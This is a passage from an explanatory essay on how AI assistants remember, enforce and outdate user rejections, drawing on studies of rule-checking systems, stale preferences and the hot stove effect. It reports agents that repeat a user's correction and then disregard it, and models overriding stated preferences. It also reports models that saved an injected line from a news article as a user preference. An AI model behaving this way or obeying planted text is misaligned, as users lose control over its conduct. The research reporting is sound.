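The difference is probably that, in the loops, the rejected edits were ones the model itself had chosen. To measure how attractive they were, Chen, Chen and Vong compared the model's choices with picking at random:

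α = ln(β / (1 − β)) − ln(u / (1 − u))

Here β is the probability that the model picks a rejected edit, and u is the share of the available edits that are rejected. If 8 of 40 edits are rejected, a model picking at random would choose a rejected one 20 per cent of the time. A model that chooses one 35 per cent of the time has an α of 0.77. When the researchers deleted the history, so that nothing marked any edit as rejected, α was 2.72 for Gemma, 2.11 for Qwen and 1.28 for Mistral. At those values, with 8 of 40 edits rejected, Gemma would choose a rejected edit 79 per cent of the time, Qwen 67 per cent and Mistral 47 per cent.

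The rejected edits were about as attractive to the models as their other earlier choices, so they seem to have been ordinary favourites, though this comparison was an afterthought and covers only a few dozen situations per model. The date library may also be a favourite. The assistant offered it because it is an obvious way to format dates, and it will be just as obvious next week. A builder who tests the assistant with a random list of banned packages could therefore get a reassuring result that doesn't apply to the library the developer declined.

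The history made Gemma 57 percentage points less likely to repeat a rejected edit and Qwen 36 points less likely, but it made Mistral 31 points more likely. Each entry included examples of what had gone wrong, and deleting these examples reduced Mistral's repeats by 31 points. Replacing them with an irrelevant passage of about the same length reduced its repeats by only 4 points, so the amount of text seems to have mattered more for Mistral than what it said. Qwen did respond to the content of the examples, while Gemma was hardly affected by them.

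A plain statement that the edits had been rejected worked better. The researchers took situations from the loops and added one sentence just before the question:

| Sentence added to the prompt | Rejected edits among the model's choices |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| A neutral list of the edits' names | About 25% |
| The same list, stating that these edits are already in use or "already tried with it and rejected" | 9% |
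| The same statement, plus "Do not propose any of them" | 3% |

The third row is the most informative, because the neutral list already controls for mentioning the names. Stating that the edits were rejected lowered the rate by a further 0.16 (95 per cent interval 0.09 to 0.22), and every model improved. The explicit prohibition reduced repeats again, mostly for Mistral, but this reduction narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. A model that reasons at length before answering repeated a rejected edit in 2 of 40 situations, compared with 18 of 40 for a similar model that doesn't.

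This suggests that an assistant should note "the user declined this library for the web shop" instead of writing a long account of the conversation. But the experiment used one catalogue, one task and fairly small models, and nobody has shown that the same sentence would work as well for a user's preferences in free-form writing or code.

### Prohibitions and tabu lists

Language models also have other problems with negative instructions. Chen, Chen and Vong cite studies in which models misunderstood negation, and one in which telling a model to avoid a subject could make it bring the subject up. They also cite Gamage (2026), who found that models become less likely to follow prohibitions over long conversations but keep following instructions to do something. When a program shortens a long conversation to save space, it can also delete the user's prohibitions. Gumaan (2026) found that agents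 using very small models were more likely to repeat a failed action when they had a record of it, even when told not to.

Builders can reduce some of these problems by also telling the model what to do. "Use the built-in date functions" gives it an action to carry out, while "don't use the library" gives it only something to avoid. This works only if the user has accepted the alternative. The developer kept the assistant's own date code, but she may not want the built-in functions everywhere.

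A more reliable approach is to remove the rejected options before the model chooses. In 1986, Glover described *tabu lists*, which record the moves a search program may not make. The program chooses only among the remaining moves, so it can't pick a forbidden one, however good it looks.

The formula that Chen, Chen and Vong use for a model's choices makes the difference clear. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to

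w · exp(−λ) if the option is a rejected one, and w otherwise

where w is the option's attractiveness and λ is the strength of the rejection. If λ is zero, the rejection has no effect. Under the paper's assumptions, the statement that edits were rejected adds 1.44 to λ, and the prohibition adds another 1.15. Suppose the assistant would otherwise choose the date library half the time. The statement would reduce this to 19 per cent, and both together to 7 per cent. With a tabu list, λ is infinite and the probability is zero.

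However, a tabu list needs a way to recognise the forbidden option. This is easy for 40 named edits, fairly easy for a package name in an install command, and much harder for a rule like "don't write in that tone".

### The gap between having a preference and following it

Coding agents show the same weakness with what users tell them. Zhou and colleagues measured the access–compliance gap with real corrections from one user's coding sessions over about two months. They found 142 cases where an agent had done something the user objected to, and turned some of these into 19 new tasks with 29 preferences to check, such as removing temporary files before finishing. Six models attempted the tasks without being told in the request itself what the user preferred:

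| How the agent could learn the preferences | Preferences it followed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Mem0, a memory system that retrieved up to five related memories | 42.5% |
| All 29 rules as text | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules as text | 54.0% |
| Relevant rules with an explicit scope and checks ("compiled" rules) | 70.1% |

The agent in the third row was given every rule and still broke 45 per cent of them, so retrieving the wrong memories can't explain its failures, though it may have contributed to Mem0's low score. Showing only the relevant rules didn't help, so having too many rules wasn't the main problem either. The agents often acknowledged a correction or repeated it in their plan, then failed to act on it. Sometimes they recognised the preference but treated finishing the task as more important.

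Compiling the rules helped a good deal, but it both gave the agent a clearer description of when each rule applied and allowed a checker to examine its work. The diagnostic can't separate the effects of these two changes, and the percentages depend heavily on what this user cared about.

### How TellOnce turns a correction into a check

The same team's system, TellOnce, automates the whole process. Suppose the assistant installs the date library, and the developer then types, "Take that out. In this project, don't add date libraries."

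1. **Detecting the correction.** A model reads her message by itself and decides whether it might contain something worth learning, leaning towards "yes" when uncertain. If so, it reads the recent conversation to work out what "that" refers to. It then identifies what she rejected, what she still accepts, and what should apply later, and supports this with exact quotations from her message. A click on "No" without a comment would leave it nothing to quote, so it couldn't create a rule.

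2. **Setting the scope.** TellOnce extracts the required behaviour with its scope, conditions and exceptions, and compares it with existing rules. "In this project" is enough for a lasting rule, whereas "for this refactor only" would not be. If the scope is unclear, the system creates no rule. It can revise or replace an old rule, but it removes one only when the user explicitly withdraws it.

3. **Compiling a check.** The system chooses one of four treatments. It can write an ordinary program to check the rule, have a language model judge compliance, show the rule to the agent as guidance without checking it, or leave an ambiguous rule inactive. In the version tested, ordinary programs handle only rules that apply everywhere without exceptions, and only three kinds of test: required fields in a structured reply, a word limit, and whether a field has a particular value. The developer's rule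 covers one project, so a model would have to judge it.

4. **Validating the check.** The system writes three to nine examples, including ones that follow the rule, break it, or fall outside it. A separate model call then labels the examples without seeing the intended answers. The system activates the check only if the labels agree and the check gives the right result on every example. It may revise a failed check up to three times, after which a clear rule remains as guidance.

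5. **Checking the work.** At the start of each turn, a model selects the rules that seem relevant and shows them to the agent, with a reminder that current instructions take precedence. The checks can then run before an action, after the agent changes a file, and before it delivers its reply.

Each check has four main outcomes, which for the developer's rule might look like this:

| Outcome | Example | What TellOnce does |
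|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | The agent formats the dates without a library | Lets it continue |
| Violated | The agent tries to install a date library | Blocks the command |
| Not applicable | The agent is changing delivery prices | Lets it continue |
| Unknown | The agent runs a set-up script that the checker can't read | Reminds the agent of the rule, but doesn't block the script |

A check that runs before the agent installs something can prevent the installation, but a later check can't undo it. If the agent breaks a rule in a file or reply, TellOnce sends the work back for revision, up to three times per user message. The agent can also appeal by presenting evidence, and TellOnce then uses another model call to check whether the violation was real. If the violation remains after the last revision, TellOnce records it and delivers the work anyway, so detecting a violation doesn't guarantee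 that the agent will follow the rule.

Zhou and colleagues tested several of these steps separately. Among 192 instructions, the system correctly stored none of the 48 that concerned only the current task, and it postponed all 24 whose conditions were unclear. It stored 113 of the 120 lasting ones, but only 105 kept their full meaning according to both independent model judges. In a separate test of 31 rules, 19 were impossible to check from the available evidence, and the system correctly wrote no checks for them. It produced checks that passed validation for only 8 of the other 12.

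The system misses a larger share of the relevant rules as rules accumulate. It found 93.3 per cent of the rules relevant to a task when there were 47 rules in total, but only 80.0 per cent when there were 497. If the system doesn't select a rule, it neither shows that rule to the agent nor checks whether the agent follows it, so adding many minor rules can make the system more likely to miss important ones.

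### How many violations remain

For the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues used two sets of tasks. In ClawArena, agents answer a series of questions while the information in their files changes. In the selected part of MemoryArena, they plan group travel. Three simulated users, each with different preferences, first corrected the agents on some tasks. The researchers then froze what each system had learned and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. The table shows how often an agent broke at least one preference on a question:

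| Tasks and model | No memory | Mem0 | TellOnce's selected rules, as text only | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 83.1% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 93.0% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 96.1% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 53.6% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 47.5% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
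| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 33.8% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

Clearly written rules account for much of the improvement even without checks. On the travel tasks, checking adds at most 2.7 percentage points. Checking matters more on ClawArena, where it removes another 15 to 16 points while the agents complete about as many tasks as before. Vahdat and Vaezipoor's unenforced rules also did well in their own tests, so written rules alone can sometimes be enough.

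The violation rates that remain on ClawArena, 34.7 to 68.8 per cent, are far too high for a rule that has to hold. The measure is strict, though, because one broken preference counts against the whole answer. If three preferences apply and an agent follows each 85 per cent of the time, it will break at least one on 39 per cent of questions.

The experiment used simulated users. The researchers checked the simulation against 790 moments in the work of five AI researchers. It was good at predicting when a person would correct an agent, but when a correction was due, it identified the person's actual objection only about two-thirds of the time. Real users may therefore give feedback that is harder to learn from. The same model, GPT-6 Luna, simulated the users, ran TellOnce's checks and scored the final results. An error in how it interpreted a preference could therefore affect both the checks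 and the scores, which would make TellOnce look better than it is.

### Rules from code review

*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules*, by two engineers at Microsoft, describes a simpler method tried in real work. A team turned accepted code-review comments into rules for its agents. The engineer who received a comment added a rule if they judged that the mistake could plausibly happen again elsewhere. The agents loaded the rules as text at the start of each session and went through a checklist before submitting code.

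Over four weeks, the collection grew from 5 to 18 behavioural rules. Only 7 of the 18 came from human reviewers; the rest came from review bots, failures in live services, and problems the agents or engineers had found themselves. The engineers tracked nine kinds of mistake, and by their count none recurred in 74 opportunities.

There was no control group without the rules, so we don't know how often the mistakes would have recurred anyway. The count of 74 opportunities is also inflated, because for each mistake the engineers counted every session after they had added the rule, whether or not the mistake could have happened in it. Only 4 of the 11 sessions were mainly about writing new code. An agent that spends a session investigating an outage has little chance to write a faulty logging command.

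One rule required agents to close every object of a certain kind after use, while another prohibited them from ever closing a particular object of that kind. The team resolved the conflict by narrowing the wording of the first rule. It also found that agents followed specific rules more reliably than general advice, although it didn't measure this separately.

### Filters, judges and guidance

Some rules can be enforced exactly, some need a model's judgement, and others are better left as advice:

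| Mechanism | Rules it suits | Example | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact filter | The forbidden thing has a name or another property that a program can test | "Don't install this library in the web shop" | Misses the same thing under another name, and can block harmless uses of the name |
| Model as judge | Somebody could decide from the available evidence, but would have to understand it | "Don't copy code from this library into the shop" | Misses some violations and reports others that aren't real |
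| Guidance | There is no clear test, or blocking good work would be worse than an occasional lapse | "Keep outside code to a minimum" | The agent ignores it, or applies it where it doesn't belong |

An exact filter is the best choice when it fits, because it applies whatever the model outputs. For the web shop, the builder can put the filter in the project's own settings, so the rule covers only that project and no model has to judge whether it applies. But if the filter looks for the library's name in every command, it will also stop the developer from uninstalling the library. If it looks only at install commands, the agent can still add the library by editing the project's list of packages. Checking that list before the agent's changes take effect would avoid both problems.

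The agent should still be told about the rule. If a filter silently rejects the library, the agent may try slightly different commands until it runs out of attempts. In the 40-edit experiment, one sentence saying that the edits had been rejected prevented most repeats, so it makes sense to use such a sentence to reduce bad proposals and a filter to catch the rest.

A model acting as judge can recognise copied code that a filter would miss, but it can also produce many false reports. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, the judge caught 23 of 24 violations and wrongly reported 2 of 24 acceptable pieces of work. If an agent that knows the rule broke it in 50 of 1,000 pieces of work, a judge with those error rates would catch about 48 of the violations and wrongly report about 79 of the 950 acceptable pieces. More than three in five of its reports would be false. The test was very small, so the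 real rates could be quite different, but a judge's report is usually a better reason to ask for a revision than to block the work outright.

Builders can also limit the judge to reporting what it finds in a text, with a quotation, as Handschuh and colleagues recommend. A program then checks that the quotation occurs in the text, and a fixed rule determines what happens next. In the web shop, the model would have to quote the lines it flags as copied by the agent and name the suspected source library. This prevents the model from inventing evidence, but the model could still attribute ordinary date code to the wrong source.

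The program also needs to distinguish a judge that finds no violation from one that fails to answer. If it treats a timeout as approval, a broken judge will let everything through. Treating a timeout as a violation may force the agent to redo good work. The program could let work continue and mark it as unchecked when the decision is easy to reverse, such as the choice of a date library. It should stop and ask the user before any action they can't undo.

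Many preferences, such as "Keep outside code to a minimum", will have to remain guidance because even a careful person couldn't say exactly when the agent has broken them. The builder could turn this one into a limit of, say, five packages, which a program could easily check, but the developer never chose that number and might object when the agent refuses to add a sixth.

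## Why outdated rejections stay in force

The filter that blocks the date library in the web shop will keep blocking it until somebody changes the filter. Suppose a year has passed, the shop now delivers to twelve countries, and the hand-written date code has failed twice when the clocks changed. The developer would now gladly accept the library. But the assistant has been given the rule and no longer suggests the library, so she gets no chance to accept it.

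A rule based on a past rejection can fail to match what the user wants for two reasons. The user or their situation may have changed since they clicked "No". Or the rule may have been wrong from the start, because the user would have said yes on most other days and the assistant never asked again. The record looks the same in both cases, but the first calls for reviewing the rule later, and the second for gathering more evidence before writing it.

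### How much preferences change

In 2009, Yehuda Koren studied preference drift in Netflix film ratings in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, a paper on recommender systems. Common methods of handling drift discarded old ratings or gave them less weight as they aged. Koren argued that both lose too much information, because old ratings can still reflect lasting taste. He instead let parts of his model vary over time to separate passing effects from long-term patterns, and it predicted ratings in the same data better than earlier models had. A binding rule can't be adjusted so finely, because it either applies in full or doesn't apply.

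More recent data gives a rough idea of how often interests last. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) used real engagement data to follow 1,554 sustained trajectories, each covering one user's interest in one category. The user kept returning to the category in 77 per cent of trajectories, while in 13 per cent the interest faded, so a system should give the old evidence less weight. These figures probably overstate how stable interests are, because only sustained interests were counted. They also describe what people engaged with, which may change at a different pace from what they decline.

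The closest evidence on rejections of an assistant's proposals is the five-month follow-up by Balepur and colleagues, in which people's new choices matched their old ones better than chance but far from perfectly. Some of the mismatch may be ordinary inconsistency rather than drift, because people who answer the same question twice in one week don't always give the same answer. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Harry and colleagues which found that people's behaviour varies more with their current state than with their lasting traits. If that holds for permission prompts, many rejections reflect the user's state at the time more than a lasting preference.

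None of these studies reports how quickly rejection rules go stale, but even a slow rate would matter because rules accumulate. For example, if 2 per cent of valid rules went out of date each month, about 22 per cent (1 − 0.98¹²) would be stale after a year. For a user who started with 50 rules, an assistant that never drops a rule would then be applying about 11 stale ones.

A rule can also go out of date while the user's values stay the same. Perhaps the developer declined the library because she distrusted its maintainers, and a foundation she trusts has since taken it over. *Human-Oriented World Model* (2026), which discusses systems that learn to support a person over time, distinguishes factual corrections from new goals. A factual correction is a reason to reconsider the evidence, while a new goal changes the grounds for the current decision without making an earlier statement wrong.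 So if she now accepts the library because the shop has grown, the assistant shouldn't conclude that it misread her the year before.

### When the assistant influences what the user wants

The assistant's own behaviour may also change her preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues study this problem in general in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Many methods for training AI systems on human preferences assume a fixed reward function, a formula that scores outcomes by how much a person wants them. In their model, the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s* is R_θ(*s*, *a*), where θ stands for the person's current preferences. The action can also change θ. A designer who treats θ as fixed may unintentionally reward the system for influencing people in ways they wouldn't want.

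Suppose the developer's preferences after a year would depend on what the assistant had done in the meantime (the numbers are invented):

| What the assistant did for a year | How much she now values hand-written date code | How much she now values the library |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked the library | 3 | 1 |
| Offered it from time to time | 2 | 4 |

After a year in which the assistant blocked suggestions to replace her own date code, the user knows that code well and sees little reason to switch. If the builder asks whether the rule still suits her, she will say it does. Had the assistant occasionally offered an alternative during that year, she would have said, just as sincerely, that the rule didn't suit her. Each policy produces preferences that favor it, so her approval today is weaker evidence for the rule than it seems.

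Judging the rule by what she wanted at the start doesn't settle the matter either, because that would tie her to a view she held before she knew how much work the date code would be. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what a system should aim for when preferences can change, and found that each either tended to cause unwanted influence or was too cautious. A builder therefore can't count on a formula to decide whether to follow the developer's earlier or later preferences. The practical question is how much the rule limits what she can find out.

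### The hot stove effect

Some rules are wrong from the start and survive anyway. Mark Twain observed that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. In 2001, Denrell and March named the *hot stove effect* after this image. It is a bias that arises when a learner avoids whatever has turned out badly. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) explains that a learner who overrates an option tries it again and discovers the mistake, while one who underrates an option avoids it and so gathers no evidence that could correct the mistake.

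Suppose the developer would accept the date library 7 times in 10, her answers are independent, and one rejection bans it permanently. The library stays available after five offers only if she accepts all five, which has a probability of 0.7⁵, or 0.17. The assistant therefore bans it within five offers with probability 0.83, although she usually wants it. If a ban requires two rejections, the library also stays available when she declines exactly once, which adds a probability of 5 × 0.3 × 0.7⁴, or 0.36. The probability of a ban then falls to 0.47.

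In general, if she declines with probability *q* and a ban requires *k* rejections, the probability of a ban within *n* offers is

1 − Σ C(*n*, *j*) *q*ʲ (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where *j* runs from 0 to *k* − 1 and C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* of the *n* offers she declines. With *q* = 0.3, the results are:

| Number of offers | One rejection bans | Two rejections ban | Three rejections ban |
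|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| 20 | Over 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Requiring more rejections postpones the ban, but as long as acceptances don't cancel rejections, the assistant will eventually place a permanent ban on anything she declines now and then. If the library would be useful on 20 occasions and one rejection bans it, the assistant will offer it about 3.3 times on average and withhold it the other 16.7 times. The ban therefore prevents about five offers she would have declined, but also about 12 she would have accepted.

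A mistaken acceptance doesn't last nearly as long. Suppose she would decline another library 7 times in 10 but happens to accept it the first time. The assistant keeps offering it, and the chance that she declines at least one of the next five offers is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8 per cent.

The example treats her answers as random draws. If they depend on the task instead, so that she declines the library for simple formatting but wants it for time zones, a rule with the right scope avoids much of the loss. But nobody can find that scope until she has declined the library for one kind of task and accepted it for another, and an early ban prevents her from doing both.

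Denrell shows that offering a rejected option less often, instead of banning it, reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. In his illustration, a learner tries something twice, and the results vary around a true average of zero with a standard deviation of 1. If the average of the first two results is positive, the learner tries it ten more times. Otherwise, it tries only once more. The learner then averages all the results.

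Consider two learners who started with averages of +1 and −1. The lucky learner has a total of 2 from the first two tries, and the ten further tries add nothing on average, so its final average is expected to be 2/12, or about 0.17. The unlucky learner has a total of −2 and only one more try, so its expected average is −2/3. Good luck gets diluted and bad luck doesn't. Over all learners, the expected average is

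−σ√*k* (*h* − *l*) / (√(2π) (*k* + *l*)(*k* + *h*))

where σ is the standard deviation, *k* the number of first tries, and *h* and *l* the numbers of further tries after a good and a bad start. With *k* = 2, *h* = 10 and *l* = 1, this gives −0.141, and 58.7 per cent of learners end up with a negative average. A permanent ban corresponds to *l* = 0, which makes the bias −0.235. With a reduced number of offers, the error also shrinks as further tries accumulate, whereas a ban fixes it in place.

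Better statistics help only partly. Denrell also considers learners who use Bayes' rule, and so allow for how little evidence they have. Their beliefs are correct on average across all learners. But under his assumptions, if a better first impression leads to more tries, most of them still end up with a belief below the average, and a minority with one well above it. So an assistant that calculates perfectly could still underrate the library for most of its users.

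The effect seems common among people. According to Denrell, experiments support it for individuals, and other researchers have used it to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. Someone who decides that a colleague is unreliable stops relying on him and so never sees him keep a promise. Taobao creates the same conditions for shoppers by filtering out products that resemble ones they rejected. *Human-Oriented World Model* makes a similar point about systems that keep offering a narrow set of options, and adds that more interaction alone won't fill the gaps.

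Unlike the cat, the assistant learns from someone else's experiences. The developer can try the library at another job, like it, and change her mind, but the assistant's rule against it stays in place unless she thinks to tell it.

### A rule whose only symptom is something missing

A user may have no reason to think of an old rejection. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026) describes telling an AI tool that collects research to bring back only peer-reviewed work, which seemed responsible at the time. Then much of the most useful material on AI and education began to appear as preprints and as white papers from AI companies. The instruction, one line near the top of a memory file, kept this material out of Illingworth's results for months.

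The tool never reported an error, and nothing in its results pointed to the rule, because "the only symptom of a rule like that is an absence", as Illingworth puts it. Colleagues kept emailing Illingworth papers that the tool should have found first. For a good while Illingworth took this as a sign of being well connected, but the emails eventually led Illingworth to check the file.

This is one person's experience, and it involved an instruction Illingworth had written rather than a rule inferred from a click. Rejection rules may be more worrying, because Illingworth at least had a chance of remembering the instruction, while the developer may never have known that her "No" became a rule.

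*Remembered as Brief* (2026), a controlled study of how a stored preference for short answers affects what an assistant leaves out, found similar unflagged omissions on a smaller scale. Even with a neutral memory, 4 to 16 per cent of answers missed a critical piece of information. When the user had stated the preference for brevity, 78 to 96 per cent of such omissions came without any sign that something was missing. Lack of space did not always explain the omissions, since one model fitted the warning about distance into a 23-word answer in a scenario about a generator.

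In the same study, Gemini and DeepSeek V4 Pro summarised a local news article that contained one line addressed to AI assistants, and every time they saved that line as the user's own preference. The user can't remember to withdraw this preference because she never stated it. With the planted preference in place, 97 to 100 per cent of omissions were not flagged.

People usually correct an assistant when its behaviour causes a problem they can see. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), which tests how well assistants remember the way users like to work with them, uses this pattern whenever a preference changes. The assistant carries out the old preference in full, and the user runs into a problem as a result, recognises the assistant's behaviour as the cause and states a new rule. In the web shop, the developer would run into the problem when her date code fails at the clock change. But she would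 most likely blame the code, or herself for having written off libraries, rather than a filter that blocked one a year earlier.

### Changes that the user only implies

If the user doesn't withdraw the rule, the assistant might still work out from her other remarks that it is outdated. She may mention that the shop now delivers to twelve countries, or that a new security team approves every package. Language models are bad at acting on such hints.

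Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026), an article on an AI-written news site, summarises a study of nine models on 27,720 test items. When users said outright that a preference had changed, the models followed the change almost perfectly. When an event only implied the change, they got 2.2 to 13.3 per cent right, significantly worse than guessing. People given the same questions got 93.3 per cent right. On the least ambiguous items, people scored 90.0 per cent and models 2.2 per cent.

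The models scored below chance, probably because the old preference drew them towards the wrong answer. According to Barlark, the researchers ruled out that the models had lost track of a long conversation, and giving the models more computing time didn't solve the problem. Some models correctly worked out in their reasoning what an event meant for the user, yet they were no more likely to act on it than models that hadn't. Zhou and colleagues saw something similar in coding agents, which repeated a correction in their plans and then ignored it.

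Accuracy rose by 52 points when the researchers framed the exchange as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation. An assistant in daily use may therefore do much better than the very low scores suggest, and those scores don't show that models are unable to draw the inference. But under the conversational framing, the models also began to override preferences that users had stated explicitly.

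*HorizonBench* looked at the same problem over longer periods, with 360 simulated users who each had a six-month history of conversations. One of them runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, after a break-up, she asks to be comforted with stories. Then a fire damages the restaurant, she wins a heritage award, and she announces a run for city council. These events change her preference from stories to step-by-step plans, though she never says so. In December, on the eve of a radio debate, she asks for a confidence boost. The model has to pick, from five replies, the one that suits her now, and one of the five is the kind of story she used to like.

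The best of 25 models got 52.8 per cent of the 4,245 items right, and ten scored below the 20 per cent expected from guessing. When the models were wrong about a changed preference, they picked the outdated option more than a third of the time, compared with a quarter expected from random errors. Shortening the history to two weeks or less didn't help, and the outdated option then accounted for nearly half of those wrong answers.

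These results are less clear-cut than the totals suggest. Models did only 2.7 points worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, so most of the difficulty did not come from change. The researchers also kept only items that five models, some of them among the 25 tested, got wrong without the history, and relaxing this filter raised average scores by 11.9 points. People weren't very good at the task either. The majority answer of three annotators was right 56 to 64 per cent of the time, far below the 93.3 per cent Barlark reports for the other study. The two tests evidently differ in how obvious the changes are. In real use, hints probably range from clear announcements to remarks that even a friend would misread.

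Sometimes nobody mentions the relevant change in conversation, so the assistant would have to look for it. In *BlindToChange*, Pruthi (2026) asked AI agents for recommendations when a recent event had ruled out an obvious choice, such as a trip itinerary when a museum had temporarily closed. Agents did up to 27.5 points worse when the request didn't mention the event than when the question was about the event itself. More than half of the failures occurred because the agents never searched to see whether the relevant fact had changed. Pruthi tested options that had become worse. A rejected library that has improved is even easier to miss, because an agent that follows the rule has no reason to look it up.

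If an assistant misses a hint that an enforced rule is outdated, the rule stays in force. TellOnce, the system built by Zhou and colleagues, removes a rule only when the user explicitly withdraws it. This protects rules from a model's bad guesses, but it also means that the ban will remain, despite the twelve countries and the new security team, until the user withdraws it.

### Old preferences that resurface

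Even after the developer says the library is fine now, her old rejection may still be in the conversation history or the memory file. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied how models handle successive values of the same thing. They call it *stale binding* when a model answers with an old value instead of the current one. In one test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B read a text that repeatedly reassigned a variable. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of that variable. It had almost no trouble with texts of the same length that had no reassignments.

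The model still had the new information. The researchers trained a simple classifier to read the current value from the model's internal state just before it answered. In dialogues about preferences where the model then gave an old value, the classifier still assigned the current one an average probability of 84.8 per cent. The failure came later, when the model selected which value to use.

A language model selects information through *attention*, a set of weights that determine how much each earlier part of the text contributes to the next word. Guo and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which the probability of copying a value equals its attention weight. If the current value has an attention score of s_c and each of *n* old values has a score of s_o, the probability of copying the current one is

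1 / (1 + *n* · exp(−(s_c − s_o)/T))

where T controls how strongly the weights respond to differences in score. Suppose the memory file contains five entries about the developer declining the library and one in which she allows it. If all six have the same score, the permission gets a weight of one in six. With an advantage of 2 (and T = 1), it gets 60 per cent. Several outdated entries can therefore outweigh a newer one together, even if each is weaker by itself.

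Mentioning an old preference again can make a model more likely to follow it. When a dialogue repeated an old value shortly before the question, Qwen answered with an old value in 75.5 to 94.5 per cent of cases. A repeated mention can look like a renewed preference, so the researchers also tried labelling it as historical, which reduced the rate to 25.5 per cent. In a separate comparison with identical messages, moving a mention clearly labelled as historical closer to the question raised Qwen's rate from 14.8 to 36.7 per cent. GPT-4o, a larger model, made no such errors in that comparison. A builder who adds "the user used to reject this library, but no longer does" to a small model's prompt could cause the model to follow the old rejection again.

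Stronger models handle simple updates well. In 24 scheduling and purchasing scenarios with revised constraints, four reasoning models each chose the best action on 88 to 95 of 96 prompts. Complicated histories are still difficult for strong models. After reading logs of 2,048 warehouse or software-release operations, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state correctly, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Both got all 40 right when given the resulting state instead of the history. A handful of preferences is much easier to follow than such a log, but the comparison is a good reason to give an assistant a list of the current rules and keep the full record elsewhere.

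Retrieving more of the record can also do harm. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Turowski (2026) gave models four statements, including one that answered the question. Replacing one unrelated statement with an obsolete version of the answer reduced accuracy from 100 to 44.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100 to 87.8 per cent for the newer Qwen3-14B. The statements were facts, not preferences, but choosing between two versions of a preference poses a similar difficulty.

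Marking the old entry as withdrawn doesn't always solve the problem. *HabitusMem* (2026) tested a memory system for changing preferences and found that one agent answered only one of ten questions about retracted preferences correctly, and another only two, although the memory had marked the retraction. The sample is very small, but these scores are far below the near-perfect results Barlark reports for stated changes. This is another case of the access–compliance gap.

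An exact filter avoids this confusion because it applies only the stored rule, however many older versions the log contains. So when the developer states a change, a filter is more dependable than a note, as long as her statement updates the filter. If it updates only the memory file, the assistant may offer the library again while the old filter still blocks its installation.

### Whether users want stability

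A defender of permanent rules can object that the user asked for stability. She rejected the library so that she wouldn't have to think about it again, and an assistant that keeps looking for signs that she has changed her mind is not leaving her alone. In *PersonaMem-v3*, people kept returning to the same interests in about three-quarters of the trajectories. This gives the objection some support, and most rules may well stay right for a long time.

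The objection is strongest when a person makes a rule to bind her future self. Someone who tells an assistant never to show her betting tips may want the rule to hold precisely when she would accept one. Her acceptance would be poor evidence that the rule is outdated. She might accept betting tips 7 times in 10, by the worked example's standard, and still be right to ban them for good.

The study that Barlark summarises also counts against assistants that revise rules on their own initiative, because the framing that made models notice implied changes also made them override explicit preferences. The developer would be entitled to complain if an assistant dropped her ban on outside code because she had mentioned being short of time.

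But these arguments support leaving the decision to the user, and a permanent rule inferred from a click doesn't leave it to her. The person who bans betting tips knows what she is giving up and why, whereas the developer only declined one installation and had no reason to distrust her own later judgement.

She can also want fewer interruptions without having considered whether she wants never to hear of the library again. Illingworth did ask for only peer-reviewed work, and the tool followed that request for months. But Illingworth wanted the best research in the field, and the request had stopped serving that purpose.

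## Setting expiry dates and asking again

The developer's "No" had no end date, so the builder has to decide whether to add one. The system can end the rule on a fixed date, weaken it gradually, review it when a relevant event occurs, or keep it in force and ask the developer from time to time whether she still wants it.

If she gave a reason, it helps with the choice. If she was about to give a demonstration, the rule should end the day after it, without anyone asking her. If she distrusts the library's maintainers, a change of owner is a good reason to ask again, since time alone won't make them more trustworthy. The builder can store such an event with the rule in a form that an ordinary program can check, such as a new owner's name in the public list of packages. This is safer than relying on the model to detect the event, because models handle implied changes badly. But it covers only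 events somebody thought of in advance, and hardly anyone would have written "ask again if the shop delivers to twelve countries".

With a fixed expiry date, the user doesn't have to do anything until the rule expires and the assistant repeats the unwanted offer. The event that starts the countdown matters as much as its length. Copilot deletes entries that go unused for 28 days, but this would work badly for rejection rules, because a rule about a library that comes up twice a year would usually be deleted before it next applied.

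Gradual weakening works well when a rejection is only evidence. A filter can't half-block an install command, though, so the builder has to choose the point at which a fading rule stops blocking, and the rule then has an expiry date after all. Suppose the chance that the rejection still holds starts at p₀ and falls to p₀e^(−λt) after *t* months, where λ is the rate at which rejections lapse. By the earlier comparison of costs, blocking beats asking only while the harm *L* of wrongly withholding the library is below *k*/(1 − *p*), where *k* is the cost of an interruption and *p* the chance that the rejection still holds. The rule should therefore stop blocking after

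t = (1/λ) · ln(p₀ / (1 − k/L))

months. If p₀ is 0.95 and 2 per cent of rejections lapse each month, that is about 18 months when the harm equals three interruptions, and less than three months when it equals ten.

### How long to wait before asking

That calculation covers only a single occasion. It leaves out a benefit of asking the developer, which is that if she says yes, the assistant can offer the library on every later occasion too.

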